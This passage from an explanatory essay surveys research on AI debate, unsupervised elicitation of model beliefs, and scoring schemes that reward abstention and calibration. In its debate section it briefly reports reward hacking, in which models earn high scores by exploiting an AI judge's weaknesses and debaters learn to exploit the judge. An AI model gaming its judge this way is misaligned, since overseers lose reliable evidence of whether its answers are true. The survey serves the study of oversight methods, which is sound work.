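Their own experiments used scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. They recruited non-experts through Prolific and arranged for about half to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

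The gain from debate is statistically significant but weaker than it looks. The judges started below 50%, so a debate that confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Guessing would not have raised the accuracy of the group with a single adviser. Each group also had fewer than a hundred judges, and the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be due to chance.

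The result was clearer when Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This mostly counted the same judges' answers in a different way, so it is not a separate confirmation. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%.

A small increase in the share of raters who prefer the true answer can greatly change how often a trained model gives it. Suppose 41.3% of raters prefer the true answer to some question. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model will give the true answer 3% of the time. If a debate raises the share of raters to 57.6%, the model will give it 96% of the time. Debate will still leave most raters preferring a false answer to some questions, so its benefit depends on how often it raises the share preferring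 the true answer above 50%.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results when the judges were models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All these judges were well behind the best models by the time the study appeared. A current judge may do better, but it may also face a better debater.

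In panels of identical models, judges in the minority also switched to the majority position after the debate more often when they had been right (26% of the time in panels of three) than when they had been wrong (18%). With seven judges built from different models, discussion instead raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain why results differ so much. On programming and logic tasks, debate helped a model acting as judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them. In the pairs of models where debate failed, the judge checked much less once it had a critic's arguments.

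In the pairs where the back-and-forth worked, one independent written critique gave most of the benefit at lower cost. A developer can therefore start with a single critique and check beforehand, on tasks with known answers, whether the critic is better than the judge.

Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to earn high scores by exploiting an AI judge's weaknesses. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved a model's mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

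### Finding what a model holds true

Another approach does not use judges. A model trained on much of the internet may represent the right answer internally even if its output is different, and a developer could try to extract that answer. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for such answers by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

They presented each question to a model twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to convert that activity into a probability that the answer is true. No one told the probe which answers were correct. Its training minimised

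(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term penalises contradictions and the second penalises indecision. If the probe gives "yes" and "no" 0.9 each, the penalty is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. At 0.5 each it is 0.25, and at 0.95 and 0.05 it is almost zero. The penalty is equally low at 0.05 and 0.95, so a probe that gets every answer backwards scores as well as a correct one, and someone still has to specify which end of the scale means "true".

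Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for whole sets of labels that fit together. They give each set of "true" and "false" labels the score

α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight items labelled at random. It then picks another item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled true. It keeps the new label if the score improves and usually discards it otherwise, though early on it keeps some labels that don't improve the score, to avoid getting stuck. The search can also return to items that already have a label, so it can correct early mistakes.

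Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels.

| Task | Probe of Burns and colleagues (%) | Labels from the search (%) | Correct labels (%) | Labels from one person each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking arithmetic solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 | not given |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 | not given |
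| More helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | not given | 65.5 |

The models did almost as well as if someone had given them the right answers. But the Llama models may have seen some of TruthfulQA's answers in training, which Wen and colleagues could not check. When the task was to choose between replies, the "correct" answer was the majority view of four people. The search therefore predicted what people generally prefer better than one person's labels did, which is useful but isn't the same as finding the truth.

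A stronger test uses a task on which models beat people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human judges picked the man's post 60% of the time. A model using labels from the search reached 80%, about the same as with correct labels. The method brought out an ability in the model that the human judges mostly lacked.

Wen and colleagues also used the search to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained on Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. But the scores came from Anthropic's regular reward model, so they measure how well the assistant met the company's existing standard.

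The method finds only concepts that the model already uses. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of good poetry doesn't include that rule.

### When a falsehood is consistent too

A set of beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. A physician in 1600 believed that fevers came from an excess of blood, that bleeding removed the excess, and that bleeding therefore cured fevers. Anyone could predict each claim from the other two. A search over a model trained on the medical books of the time would have labelled all three "true" and rejected the one correct statement that didn't fit.

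*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that seeking consistency will usually help. It treats consistency as a guard against reading too much into a few examples, and argues that a model trained on a huge amount of text is the best available guide to which patterns are real. The guarantee depends on the quality of that text, so it is weakest on widely repeated mistakes.

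A method meant to identify true statements can also end up sorting them by some other property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including the probe of Burns and colleagues and a method similar to Wen's search that needs less compute. They used politicians' claims labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the task was to identify accurate claims, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

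A hint of approval in the question can also sway a method meant to free models from human approval. Canavan and colleagues took arithmetic problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a character who endorsed one of the two at random. Most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points, while adding stray punctuation instead lowered most of them by less than five.

The methods were also overconfident where no correct answer exists. On a mixture of arithmetic and political value statements, their confidence was about as high for the value statements as for the arithmetic. Combining several probes, or adding some easy questions with known answers, helped only partly. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning, and larger models may separate truth from politics better. A developer could check this only on questions with known answers, but the methods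 are most needed for questions without them.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Even if nobody can make a model right about everything, developers can train it to admit ignorance. Most tests discourage this by scoring both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. In September 2025, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues proposed penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers.

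When t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because it gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. At 60% it should abstain, because it would lose an average of 0.6 points by answering. Raising t to 90% raises the penalty for a wrong answer to 9 points, which might suit questions about drug doses.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older model scores higher on the usual measure, the share of correct answers. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

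Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. These models made fewer false statements than models whose reward only distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This scoring teaches a model when to admit ignorance but not to say how sure it is, since a correct answer earns the same point whether the model was 55% or 99% confident.

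To train a model to state its confidence accurately, the score has to depend on the confidence it states. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer and the probability that it was right. They rewarded correct answers and subtracted a Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correctness, made calibration worse. The combined reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of question that the models had not trained on.

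All these rules need an answer key. If the key came from a majority vote of people who think the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, a well-trained model would learn to answer "Philadelphia" with high confidence. Its confidence would be calibrated to its raters' approval rather than to the truth. Even a model that could identify the correct answer would lose points for answering "Harrisburg", so training would teach it that "I don't know" is the safer reply.
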